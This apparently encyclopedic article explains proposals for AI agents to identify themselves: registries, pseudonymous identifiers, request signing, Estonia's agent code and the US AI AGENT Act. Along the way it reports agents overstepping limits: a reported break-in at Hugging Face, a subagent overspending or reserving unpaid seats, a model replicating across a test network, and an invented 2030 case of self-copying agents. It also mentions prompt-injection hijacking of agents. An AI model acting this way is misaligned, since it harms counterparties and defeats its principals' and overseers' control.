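# Should AI agents identify themselves by default? Registration, traffic labels and permission reports

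## What it means for an AI agent to announce itself

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending requests to websites, buying things or running code, with little step-by-step instruction from a person. Agents now do a good deal of ordinary business on the internet, and the shops, services and people they deal with often cannot tell that they are agents. Some researchers, standards engineers and legislators want agents to announce themselves, which can mean disclosing that they are automated, who is responsible for them, or what they have permission to do. Proponents disagree about which of these facts an agent should disclose, to whom, and whether disclosure should be mandatory.

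Chan, Ezell and colleagues made an early case for agent identification in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They defined "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom certain agents are used. One of their proposals was the agent identifier, a mark showing whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. They worried mainly that an agent with no human in the loop can take several consequential actions before anyone notices. An investigator would then need some way to find the user behind it. They did not call for immediate adoption of identifiers, and asked for more work on the risks to privacy and the concentration of power.

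### A flight with a price limit

Suppose a traveller, Dana, asks an agent to book a return flight from Chicago to Lisbon for no more than $900. Dana is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The company that runs the agent is its provider. The agent compares dates, chooses a plan and starts a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the job, to buy the ticket on the airline's website. The airline is the counterparty, the party the agent deals with.

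Subagents complicate identification. Chan and colleagues pointed out that each additional subagent can itself malfunction or be attacked, that stopping an agent may require stopping its subagents too, and that, as of 2024, there were no methods for determining when an agent had created one.

Announcing an agent can mean three things. The provider can register the agent in a database that links its identifier to a responsible party. It can label what the agent sends, so that requests to the airline carry a mark of automation, or an email to a Lisbon hotel includes a line saying an AI wrote it. Bot disclosure laws require similar labels on some automated accounts. Or the provider can file a permission report, which records what the agent may access and do. Dana's agent, for example, may read her calendar, charge her card up to $900 and start subagents, but may not touch her work email.

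Registration, traffic labeling and permission reporting can each happen without the others. A label might not identify anyone, a registered agent may send traffic that looks like it comes from an ordinary browser, and a permission report may be stored in a file that the airline never sees.

Dana would certainly prefer that the airline never see the $900 limit, because a seller who knows that the buyer will go to $900 has little reason to offer $640. This is one reason to treat counterparties and overseers as separate audiences. Counterparties have to decide, often within a fraction of a second, whether to serve a request and on what terms. Overseers, the people responsible for watching, investigating or stopping agents (such as a regulator, an employer's security team or an incident investigator), need to know what an agent may do and compare that with what it did. The two audiences also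 see different things. As Chan and colleagues noted, the company operating an agent can generally see all of its outputs, while an outside service sees only the ones that concern it. If the subagent pays $940, the airline sees an ordinary sale, but someone with both the $900 limit and the purchase log can see that the subagent overspent.

### Four terms from computer security

Security engineers split the question "who is this?" into identification, authentication, authorisation and attestation, and much of the argument about announcing depends on which of these a scheme settles. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the first three separately for agents.

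Identification gives an agent a name or number that tells it apart from other agents and from people. It doesn't prove that the software using that name or number has any right to it.

Authentication tests that right, usually with a signature, which is cryptographic proof that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. A valid signature does not rule out a stolen key, and it cannot distinguish between agents that share one. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run their agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. They also point out that a credential verifying an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behaviour, since the same model can give different outputs on the same input.

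Authorisation determines what an agent may do once its identity is established. Agents mostly receive it by delegation, as when Dana authorises the agent and the agent authorises the subagent. Otsuka and colleagues say that each step must narrow the permissions, so the subagent should have permission to buy one ticket for up to $900 but no access to the calendar. They also find no deployed standard for checking a chain of several delegations. Authorisation also does not prove that Dana would approve of the result, since an $899 ticket with two overnight layovers is within the limit.

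Attestation is a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, about what device or software is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, sets out the roles involved. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" uses the appraisal to decide whether to trust the attester. For example, a bank's system might refuse to transact with a machine unless the appraisal shows that the machine is in a good state. Attestation does not prove who operates the machine or what the software will do with a new web page or instruction.

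In NIST's paper, Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has some control over both the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources, such as those the airline faces, to possible later work.

### How a website identifies its visitors today

When a program asks a website for a page, it sends a short block of text. One line of that text is the User-Agent string, which names the software and usually its version. Under the IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for requests and responses on the web, a program should send this line with every request unless configured not to. The program writes the string itself, and the standard gives the website no way to check it. To make an agent look like Google's Chrome browser, a programmer can copy Chrome's string into the agent's code.

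The IETF mildly discourages copying another program's name. Under its standard, software makers should not use one another's product names to declare compatibility, and if a program "masquerades" as another, the recipient may assume that the user wants pages tailored to that other program. The standard therefore treats copying as a matter of page layout and hardly as deceit. Agents can also have an honest reason to copy a name. Meunier (2025), in *Web bot auth Glossary*, a draft by an engineer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, observes that an agent may be driving a real copy of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. A browser-like string is therefore weak evidence that an agent intends to hide.

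Under the same web standard, a robot "SHOULD" send a From line with a valid email address, so that a site's operator can reach the person responsible if the robot causes trouble. Nothing verifies that address either, and the IETF tells servers not to use it for access control, because anyone who receives or observes the request can read it.

Websites also look at the IP address, the numerical network address from which a request arrives. It is harder to fake than a string because the reply has to go back to it, and a provider can publish the list of addresses that its agents use. Meunier objects that cloud companies own large blocks of addresses and rent them out, so a published list does little to show which business is using an address. Dedicated blocks are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from earlier owners. If Dana's agent runs on her own laptop, it uses her home address,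 so a site can't distinguish it from Dana by IP address. Some sites also look up the domain name registered for an address, a check called reverse DNS. In *Web Bot Auth*, a proposal for new IETF work on the problem, Nottingham (2025) finds "limitations and deficiencies" in all of these techniques.

A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors may or may not fetch. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994 for crawlers, the programs that follow links and collect pages for search engines. Under the current specification, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, a crawler chooses its own name, finds the section of the file addressed to that name and follows the rules there. The rules are requests, "not a form of access authorization". Owners can use the file to tell visitors what they want, but can't learn from it who visited.

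### What "by default" can mean

A default is whatever happens when nobody makes a special choice, and there are three places to build one.

The first is the model, which a developer can train to tend to disclose that it is an AI, for instance when it writes to the hotel in Lisbon. The model keeps this tendency in software that its developer has never seen, but a user's instructions may override it, and it may sometimes fail. Usually the model writes the email but the browser software around it writes the User-Agent string, so an agent whose model discloses in every email can still send traffic that looks human.

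A default can instead be a setting in the agent software, the program that connects the model to a browser, an inbox or a payment card. With the setting on, the software labels every message. But whoever runs the software can usually change the setting, and if the code is open source, anyone can delete the labeling code from their own copy.

The remaining place to add identification is the provider's own infrastructure. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider can attach a label or signature to every outgoing request, regardless of what the model does. This is the most dependable of the three places but also the narrowest, since it works only for agents that a provider hosts. It doesn't cover a model running on Dana's laptop or a subagent that starts on another company's servers.

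### What deployed agents disclose

The best count of current practice is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 95 products and kept 30 that were publicly available, general in purpose and able to work with limited supervision. Each product also had to meet at least one of the following criteria: heavy public interest (at least 10,000 online searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields about each product, and another annotator reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, and 23% responded in some form.

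| Practice, as of December 31, 2025 | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default disclosure to users or third parties | 21 |
| Provider publishes stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges | 7 |
| Chrome-like User-Agent strings, sent from home or local addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographic signature on each web request | 1 |

These counts come from public documents. Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments, such as sending an agent to a website to see what information the site received. Their summary of the first row, that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature" by default, is therefore stronger than their method allows. Some of the 21 may disclose it even though no document mentions this, and some of the other nine may disclose less than their documents describe. The selection also favours large firms and leaves out agents that companies build for internal use.

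Even so, the second and third rows together cover at most 13 products, so at least 17 are in neither group. For those, website owners have no published name and address range to check against, and no admission that their traffic looks like a browser's.

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. The signing is a default in the provider's infrastructure, and a website can check each signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. The business platforms mostly let their customers decide whether to disclose, which makes disclosure a setting. The Index has almost nothing on trained habits. Its entry for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, cites a usage policy that forbids using Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human, but this is a rule for customers, not evidence of how the model behaves. The entry also shows that an announcement can be partial.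 Anthropic documents the names that its software puts in the User-Agent string but publishes no fixed address ranges, so a site can read the name but can't check it against a list of addresses. The makers of an agent called Browser Use, by contrast, advertise that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

### The main positions

Staufer and colleagues take the gaps as a sign that voluntary reporting is not enough and structured requirements may be needed. Others draw quite different conclusions.

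- Advocates of accountability want every agent that can do something consequential to be traceable to a person or company that answers for it.
- Some legislators would have a government keep the register.
- Another camp would have each organisation register its own agents and their permissions, for the use of its own security team.
- Supporters of Web Bot Auth, the IETF working group set up after Nottingham's proposal, want providers to sign their agents' web requests voluntarily.
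- Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, object that naming each bot lets sites discriminate even against bots that serve the public interest, and the alternative is an anonymous credential, a token that proves membership of an approved group without showing which member holds it.
- Opponents of any duty to announce argue that honest agents would bear its costs, in blocked requests and worse terms, while agents with something to hide would stay silent.

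## The case for tying every consequential agent to a responsible person

Advocates of traceable agents start with the person an agent has harmed. That person cannot sue the software, which has no legal standing and owns nothing, so they have to find a person or company to sue. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a lawsuit depends on having somewhere to serve the papers. People can sue a company without first tracking down its shareholders because states long ago made each company register an address and name someone to receive legal documents, but no such record exists for agents.

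Harsher liability rules would not fill the gap. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines on three kinds of deployment: one firm builds and runs the agent, two known firms share the work, or nobody can identify the builder or the operator. In the last case all five doctrines fail, because even strict liability, which makes a defendant pay without proof of fault, requires an identifiable defendant.

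Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that anyone who runs an agent risks being liable for what it does, so even careful people would prefer, other things equal, that their agents be hard to trace. If their agents are hard to trace, they have less reason to stay careful. They call the tie between an agent's actions and a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers.

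The proposal is that any agent doing consequential things should carry an identifier that leads to a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can sue and be sued. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) explain "consequential" by analogy with people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would ask more of agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Looking up fares to Lisbon would surely not count as consequential, but buying the ticket might, depending on where the spending threshold is set.

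### What an ID would contain

Early versions of this idea were more tentative. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, left open which of an agent's outputs should carry an identifier and who should see it. The paper suggested attaching an "agent card" to the identifier. The card could list the underlying AI system, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind the agent. A regulator who heard about a financial scam could use the identifier on the payments to find the agent's card, then ask the provider to investigate the agent or shut it down.

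Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, worked out the details. They proposed IDs for instances, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session with its own history. A product name would be too coarse, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if, for example, an attacker has hijacked one of them. Each ID would have an identifier, half of it naming the system and half the instance, and a set of attributes. They tentatively suggested these attributes:

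- a system card, which is the developer's document about the system's abilities and test results
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of the instance's "ancestors" and "descendants", meaning the instances that created it and the ones it created

The user's name is not on the list. The paper suggests that including it might be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, and perhaps only for government authorities to see. The services, users and other agents that deal with an instance would receive its ID directly, while auditors and regulators would get it from those parties or from records. Recipients also need to know that nobody altered the ID in transit, that its claimed issuer did issue it, and that the instance presenting it did not copy it from another.

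Their best example is a phone scam. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent starts subagents with several different providers. The telephone company records each subagent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs from the call records to the providers and follow the ancestor links back to the first agent and its user.

Chan and colleagues admitted that the gain is smaller than it looks. Even without IDs, the police could trace IP addresses through internet service providers, so on a conservative reading the IDs only save time. A scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing providers that don't issue them or by running the agents at home, unless the telephone company refused to connect any agent without one.

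*IDs for AI Systems* acknowledged other limits too. An attacker who uses someone else's ID can get an innocent user accused, and that user may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. Owners can lend their IDs. Services can use a long-lived ID to track a user across the internet, as they do with cookies. The paper therefore recommended only limited experiments and said services should stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how many requests they could make.

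A year later, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguished an agent's ID from identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to the agent. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone has good reason to ask, much as internet service providers share subscriber details in criminal investigations. The paper also identified more dangers. Attackers can steal IDs, or use leaked logs to learn which agents are worth attacking and which websites they visit, then plant instructions there to hijack them. Fear of exposure may also discourage whistleblowers.

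How such an intermediary would work for agents remained an open question. Hadfield, one of the paper's senior authors, tries to answer it in her 2026 proposal with Hendrycks and Wu.

### A pseudonym with a name behind it

The design came out of a workshop that Hadfield and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety held on August 8 and 9, 2026, for 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. The previous month, agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Investigators traced those agents, but Hadfield and colleagues think later attacks could be harder to attribute.

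Under their design, Dana's agent would first register with a third-party registry, which would record Dana as the agent's principal. The agent would then receive a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID, which shows that a legal person is responsible for the agent without revealing who. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a licence plate, which doesn't tell a passer-by who owns the car but can be traced to the owner through a registry.

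The comparison with a licence plate is inexact, because a plate looks the same to everyone. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means each website receives a different identifier for the same user, so that two websites can't match their records. If the airline and the hotel see different strings for Dana's agent, they can't combine what they know about her, which is a good answer to the worry about cookies. But they also can't discover that the same agent is misbehaving at both businesses. Only the registry can, which makes it more powerful and more necessary than the registry behind a licence plate.

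The agent also files a profile with the registry. Hadfield and colleagues expect profiles to vary by industry, with some standard parts. One is an "agent bill of materials", which lists the models the agent uses, the evaluations they have gone through and the agent's provider. The profile also names the principal, states what the agent may do and who approved it, and can include other fields, such as a general description of the agent's goal.

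A counterparty can then ignore identity, confirm only that a PPID exists, or, if the agent permits, ask about particular parts of the profile. The design also allows a neutral third party to hold sensitive data in escrow, including the link between a PPID and a name. The third party discloses some or all of this data only under due process of law, when an agent's actions have caused harm.

Hadfield and colleagues say that none of this needs new legislation or a new government body, since industry could start with existing standards. This is hard to reconcile with Hadfield's own article on legal infrastructure, where Hadfield notes that a private registry can manage relationships only among its members and the parties to a transaction, and that dealing with third parties would require public registration. Suppose a runaway agent overloads the website of a small hotel that never joined any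 registry. The hotel may have no right to an answer from the agent's registry. Such bystanders are the strongest argument for recourse, but a voluntary registry serves them worst. Hadfield would also require counterparties to check an agent's registration, so that revoking it would effectively shut the agent off. Estonia's agent code and a US bill are attempts at government registers.

### Registration with money behind it

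Naming the person responsible for an agent is of limited use if that person can't be made to pay. Arbel and colleagues observe that a principal may be bankrupt, dead or outside the court's reach. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) proposes a three-tier register, modelled on company law, and the highest tier deals with this problem directly.

Basic registration gives an agent only a unique identifier. Standard registration records what the agent is for, who is responsible for it, what data it may access and how autonomous it is, according to the summary by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) in *Law at the Speed of AI*. In exchange, the registrant gets legal protections, of which Werbach considers limited liability the main attraction. If registrants abuse this protection, courts can set it aside and hold them personally liable. Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees a sum for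 meeting claims, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

Werbach hopes that the information in the register will let insurers price the risk of agents, and that cheaper insurance will attract more registrants without a government mandate. But a legislature or the courts would still have to recognise the limit on liability, because Dana can't limit her liability to strangers by signing up with a private database. Victims would get a bond that is available when they need it, but might lose their claim on the rest of a rich principal's money.

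### Tracing Dana's subagent

Suppose Dana's agent and its subagent are both in the registry, with their entries linked. When the subagent reaches the checkout page, the airline sees a PPID and confirms with the registry that it is valid. The airline might also ask whether the subagent is authorized to spend $640, and the registry could reply "yes" without revealing the $900 limit. But an airline that can then ask about $800, $1,000 and $900 will find the limit in a few queries. The agent can help prevent this by controlling which queries to permit, and a registry could also allow only one question about price per purchase.

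Suppose the subagent malfunctions and reserves 300 seats that it never pays for. The airline reports the PPID to the registry, which can alert the subagent's provider, and the provider shuts the subagent down. None of these steps requires Dana's name. If the airline wants compensation, it seeks a court order to open the escrowed record. The subagent's entry leads to the parent agent, whose profile names Dana and the provider.

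The investigator still has to work out whose fault it was. Dana may have asked only for one cheap flight. The provider's software may have had a bug, or a travel website may have contained hidden instructions that hijacked the subagent. The investigator can use the identifier to find out whose logs to request, but has to determine the cause from the logs themselves.

The scheme adds little when an agent buys a ticket, because the airline already has a passenger's name and a payment card. Hadfield notes that agents available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's Operator, could not buy an airline ticket until the user entered both. The PPID matters more when nobody gives a name, as with the 300 unpaid reservations or a flood of fare searches.

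Even there, tracing has an alternative. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that client-server software, in which a server decides which client requests to accept, already handles several of the problems that worry lawyers, and arguably does so better than the law handles them with human agents. An airline that releases unpaid seats after ten minutes would lose little to Dana's subagent, whoever owned it. Such controls work well against harms that a server can detect and block, but they do much less for someone who has already sent money to a scammer.

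### Copies, forks and very short lives

A person has one body and usually one name. Software can copy itself in a moment, and one agent can become two agents with different histories. Hadfield and colleagues say that an ID system must be able to track an agent's genealogy and work for agents that exist for "20 milliseconds or 20 years", but they don't give rules for doing it. *IDs for AI Systems* has the most specific ones:

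| Event | What happens to the ID |
|---|---|
| A user opens a new chat | The provider issues a new ID |
| A user reloads a saved session | The session keeps its original ID |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues both versions | Each version gets its own ID, with a link to the ancestor |
| A user combines several instances into one | The combination gets a new ID, with links to its parts |
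| A user fine-tunes the system, training it further | The system half of the identifier changes, with a link to the old one |

These rules work only if the provider can see the event. A user can paste the text of an old session into a new chat, which creates an unlinked copy. A program on the user's own computer can combine the answers of two instances without either provider knowing. Providers could look for these copies by comparing a user's inputs across sessions, but Chan and colleagues thought such invasive measures might be appropriate only in high-stakes domains.

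If the aim is only to find the responsible person, many of these puzzles don't matter. If Dana's agent splits into seventeen copies that all work for her, the airline's lawyers don't care which copy reserved the seats. The distinction matters when copies work for different principals. Someone might copy Dana's agent, credentials included, and run it for their own purposes, and an investigator who couldn't tell the copies apart would pursue Dana.

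Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. It starts seventeen copies of itself and calls on agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The log shows that an agent with a plausible name and version number approved the connection, but nobody claims that agent, and some of the others involved no longer exist.

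The records therefore have to outlast the agents. Blycha and colleagues, writing about military swarms, would give each subagent a credential narrower than its parent's and record it as a "child entry", so that investigators can trace its actions after it is gone. This is awkward for the shortest-lived agents, because a message from Chicago to a server in Europe and back takes around a tenth of a second, five times the whole life of a 20-millisecond agent. A parent agent would have to issue the child's credential itself and report it to the registry afterwards. The registry would then miss any child whose parent failed to report it, and a malfunctioning parent is the least likely to report properly.

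Arbel and colleagues think that thin identity would fall short even if it worked perfectly. A careful and solvent principal often can't predict or prevent what an agent does, so punishing the principal deters nothing. They want the law to give AI agents incentives of their own, which requires sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, or "thick" identity. This brings back all the puzzles about copies, because fining the wrong unit won't deter the one responsible.

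*How to Count AIs* proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and lose it in court, so the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Owners would normally risk no more than their stake, though the paper points to existing doctrines that can make them liable for more. The claim about shared control is a prediction from economic theory, and it depends on AIs pursuing stable goals well enough to respond to a fine, whereas the case for thin identity requires only that people want to avoid being sued.

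Neither works simply for a copy that has no responsible person. Blycha and colleagues cite tests by a team at Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers of a small network in four of five trials, although the testers had made the computers trivial to break into. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, notes that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today, so there is no legal penalty to threaten them with. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, asks how anyone can impose a duty when there is nobody to impose it on. In practice the duty falls on the firms that the agent needs, such as compute providers and payment companies, which would face liability for serving an unregistered agent. For these agents, registration therefore works by cutting off the services they need rather than by identifying an owner.

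### Who pays for the registry, and who audits it

Hadfield and colleagues leave both questions open. The answers matter because a PPID is only as reliable as the registry's check that Dana exists and agreed to be the principal.

Website privacy seals set a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, but often did no checking. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites research which found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Chan and colleagues take this as a reason to oversee certifiers and make them disclose their methods. A registry funded by registrants' fees would have the same incentive to check poorly, since the people with the most to hide would pay for the laxest check. Werbach's plan to keep the register on a blockchain would make entries hard to alter, including false ones.

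If the registry charged a fee for every entry, people would have a reason to leave out short-lived subagents, which are the hardest agents to trace by other means. Charging per principal would avoid this, but heavy users would then cost the registry far more than they paid.

Even an honest registry is dangerous because it records who is behind every pseudonym. With pairwise identifiers, it may also be the only party that can connect all of an agent's dealings. Hackers would want that database, and *IDs for AI Systems* warned that overreaching governments could force a provider with a similar one to reveal its users. Escrow protects Dana from a curious airline but much less from whoever controls the escrow, which is one reason some engineers prefer anonymous credentials. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a federated registry, which would split the work among several operators,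 but the draft has no formal standing at the IETF.

Blycha and colleagues give the fullest proposal for oversight. They want a registry independent of every company that builds or runs agents, with an operator that owes a court or regulator duties of confidentiality and accurate record-keeping. Records would omit names where possible. A government could fund and run the registry itself, or it could set the standards and accredit another operator, so that it would not have to pay to build the registry.

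## Government registers: Estonia's agent code and the US AI AGENT Act

Unlike the operator of a private registry, a government can bind people who never joined its register and order its own offices to use it. Bills in Estonia and the United States would each create a government register, but for different purposes. The Estonian bill would let a person obtain a second identification number for software that acts in their name. The American bill would open large online platforms to consumers' agents, but the companies behind those agents would have to register before the agents could get access.

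### Estonia's plan, from June to November

*Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Government of Estonia, 2026) made the plan public on June 17, 2026. Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from his AI advisory board for "AI ID codes", under which agents could act for people, companies or organisations within set limits. The June plan covered permissions as well as registration, so an owner could specify whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a certain sum. The government wanted people to be able to use an AI assistant without giving it access to all of their rights, services and data. If Dana lived in Tallinn, she could have attached a limit like her $900 one to her agent's identity under this plan.

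The plan had become narrower by October. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a story from the Estonian broadcaster ERR, the draft would link an "agent code" to a person and store it in a shared register. Authorities could then check on whose behalf an agent is acting. The article doesn't mention a way for shops or other private parties dealing with an agent to do the same.

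The ministry first planned to let both individuals and companies register, with several agents per person. Now only individuals may register, with one agent each, and the government will assess how the system works before it considers expanding it. This is a sensible enough way to run a trial, because mistakes in a small register are easier to fix. But the trial excludes companies, which probably run most of the agents that do consequential business, so the government won't learn much about those agents.

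Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, defends the plan with an example very close to Dana's. An agent that searches for a cheaper flight, buys it and selects a seat may need the owner's credit card details. Vahtras calls this a security risk and cites it as a reason for state regulation. But the agent code wouldn't remove this risk, because the agent would still hold the card number.

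The Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости, in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), reported that officials allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had all criticised it, the paper said, while other ministries had not commented. Daily Baltic reported that only the State Chancellery, and no ministry, had endorsed the draft by the deadline.

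The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on November 12 to amend the Public Information Act so that people can register an agent code, as Teige (2026) reported in *Estonia's Code for AI*. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, still has to pass the bill before it becomes law, which normally takes three readings.

### How a number helps with delegation

Estonia's reason for legislating a second number, for software, is easier to understand once one sees how Estonians use their personal ID numbers. The clearest explanation is *Built for Delegation* by Luukas Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government. It describes the design as it stood in August, and Ilves stresses that the views are personal.

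Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. State registries, banks, pharmacies and school portals file their records under it, so data exchanged between systems can be matched to the right person. The code isn't secret and appears on invoices and class lists. Knowing someone else's code doesn't let you log in or sign as them, because that takes an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, with its own keys and PINs. In computer security terms, the code is used for identification and the card or phone for authentication.

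Authorisation comes on top of these. An Estonian accountant who files a company's taxes uses her own login, not the owner's, with rights the company has granted her. Each grant is a record that links the code of whoever gives the authority to the code of whoever receives it, and states what the authority covers and when it ends. The grants can be very specific, and Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone.

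Agents currently have no place in these records. The tax office can see that the accountant isn't the owner, what she may do and until when, but if software does the same job through the owner's login, the tax office sees only the owner. The agent code would give the software a number to enter in the receiving column. Ilves expects the code to have the same format as a personal code but begin with a 9, and to be kept in a separate register that links the agent to its owner.

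Suppose Dana, now an Estonian taxpayer, gets such a code for her agent. In the tax portal, she gives the code permission until the end of March to prepare her return but not to submit it. Her agent logs in under the code and fills in the return, then Dana reads it and signs with her own card. If she later finds a strange deduction, the portal's log shows whether she or the agent entered it. This works only if the portal accepts agent codes and the agent can prove that it is allowed to use this one.

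Ilves doesn't think every agent needs its own code. Citing the technologist Taavi Kotka, Ilves says a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day, and needs one separate identity to entrust to all of them. On this reading, a limit of one code per person would hardly restrict how many agents someone can run. Daily Baltic describes the rule more strictly, as one *agent* per person, which Dana would exceed if her agent started a subagent.

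If one code does cover all of Dana's software, an investigator can use it to identify Dana but not the program that acted. That is enough to find a person to sue, but little help in finding out what went wrong. The Estonian code is less specific than the session-level IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed.

The Estonian agent code is also nearly the opposite of the pairwise pseudonym that Hadfield and colleagues propose, because its usefulness comes from being the same everywhere. If agent codes work like personal codes, an airline and a hotel could both record Dana's code, and either could recognise it in the other's files. They could then discover that the same person's software was misbehaving at both, but they could also piece together her travels. Estonians already accept this trade-off for their personal codes, which may be why the privacy objection that dominates the American and academic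 debate is less prominent in Estonia than the security objection.

### Cybernetica's objections and the replies to them

The security objection comes from Cybernetica, an IT company that Daily Baltic calls an architect of Estonia's e-government. In 11 pages of comments, the company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and inadequately prepared. It warned that adopting the draft as written could be dangerous and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, argued that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need authentication and a way to sign that are about as strong as those of an ID card or its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID.

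An agent that has only a code can type it into a form, but so can anyone else who has seen the code, and Estonian codes are public by design. A website that received Dana's agent code would have no reason to believe that Dana's agent sent it. The agent would more likely keep using Dana's own login, because that works, and the log would show Dana, as it does today.

Now suppose the agent has a weak credential, such as a password in a file on Dana's laptop, and Dana has given the code broad authority over her affairs. An attacker who couldn't get past her ID card could steal the file instead. Ansper's more serious worry is that weak agent security combined with broad authority could lower the security of the whole system. This is hard to fix. An ID card is strong partly because a person has to type a PIN each time, but an agent that had to wait for a PIN at every step could do little on its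 own.

Vahtras replied that the codes would not give AI agents their own identities, and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is a retreat from June, when the government promised "digital identities for AI agents" in its own headline. His reply is a good answer to the fear that Estonia is about to recognise software as a kind of person, which Ilves also blames on excitable headlines. It is a weaker answer to Ansper, because a code that anyone can type doesn't reliably distinguish people from machines.

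Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that the government wants to tell whether a person or an agent performed an action, and also to guarantee that agents' actions are safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. A number can help tie an action to a person, but it can't make the action safe. According to the article, some critics call the plan a PR stunt, while its supporters call it a bold step.

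Ilves wrote the essay two months before Cybernetica's objections became public, but it shows that the two sides agree on a lot. Ilves would agree with Ansper that a number alone provides no security, and describes the linked identity as something that a person's software can "authenticate as and act through", which requires a credential. The two sides still disagree about what to do first. The argument for issuing numbers first is that a tax portal can't record a grant of authority to an agent that has no number, and its engineers need a fixed format to build for. The argument for waiting is that people will start to rely on the numbers before anyone can check them.

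Lepasepp and Paavle (2026), two lawyers at the firm Sorainen, take a middle position in *Advokaadid*. They call the plan a bold step but think that a real breakthrough also requires solving authentication, mandates and liability. Some of that work has begun elsewhere in the government. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a project to prepare the rules and technical foundations that public services need to deal safely with agents, including ways to verify an agent's authority and trace its actions. Ansper's objection seems correct if services begin to accept the codes before that work is finished, but it is much weaker if the work is finished first.

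### The AI AGENT Act

The American bill grew out of concern about competition. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. Its full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). A one-page summary from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), says customers need real choices among agents to keep a few companies from dominating the market.

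A large shopping platform could admit its own agent and shut out all others, which would leave Dana with only the platform's agent to use there. The bill addresses this risk by creating a legal category called the custodial user agent, or CUA. According to DLA Piper's (2026) summary of the June draft, a CUA is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Dana's travel agent could qualify if she named it as hers, limited it to one return flight for at most $900, kept a record of that limit and could cancel the arrangement at any time. It couldn't qualify while posing as Dana, on any natural reading of "transparent".

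The definition covers only large platforms, so smaller companies have no duty to deal with CUAs. This makes sense in a competition law, since a family hotel that turns away agents doesn't harm the market for agents. The size limit also means that the register wouldn't cover most of the websites an agent visits.

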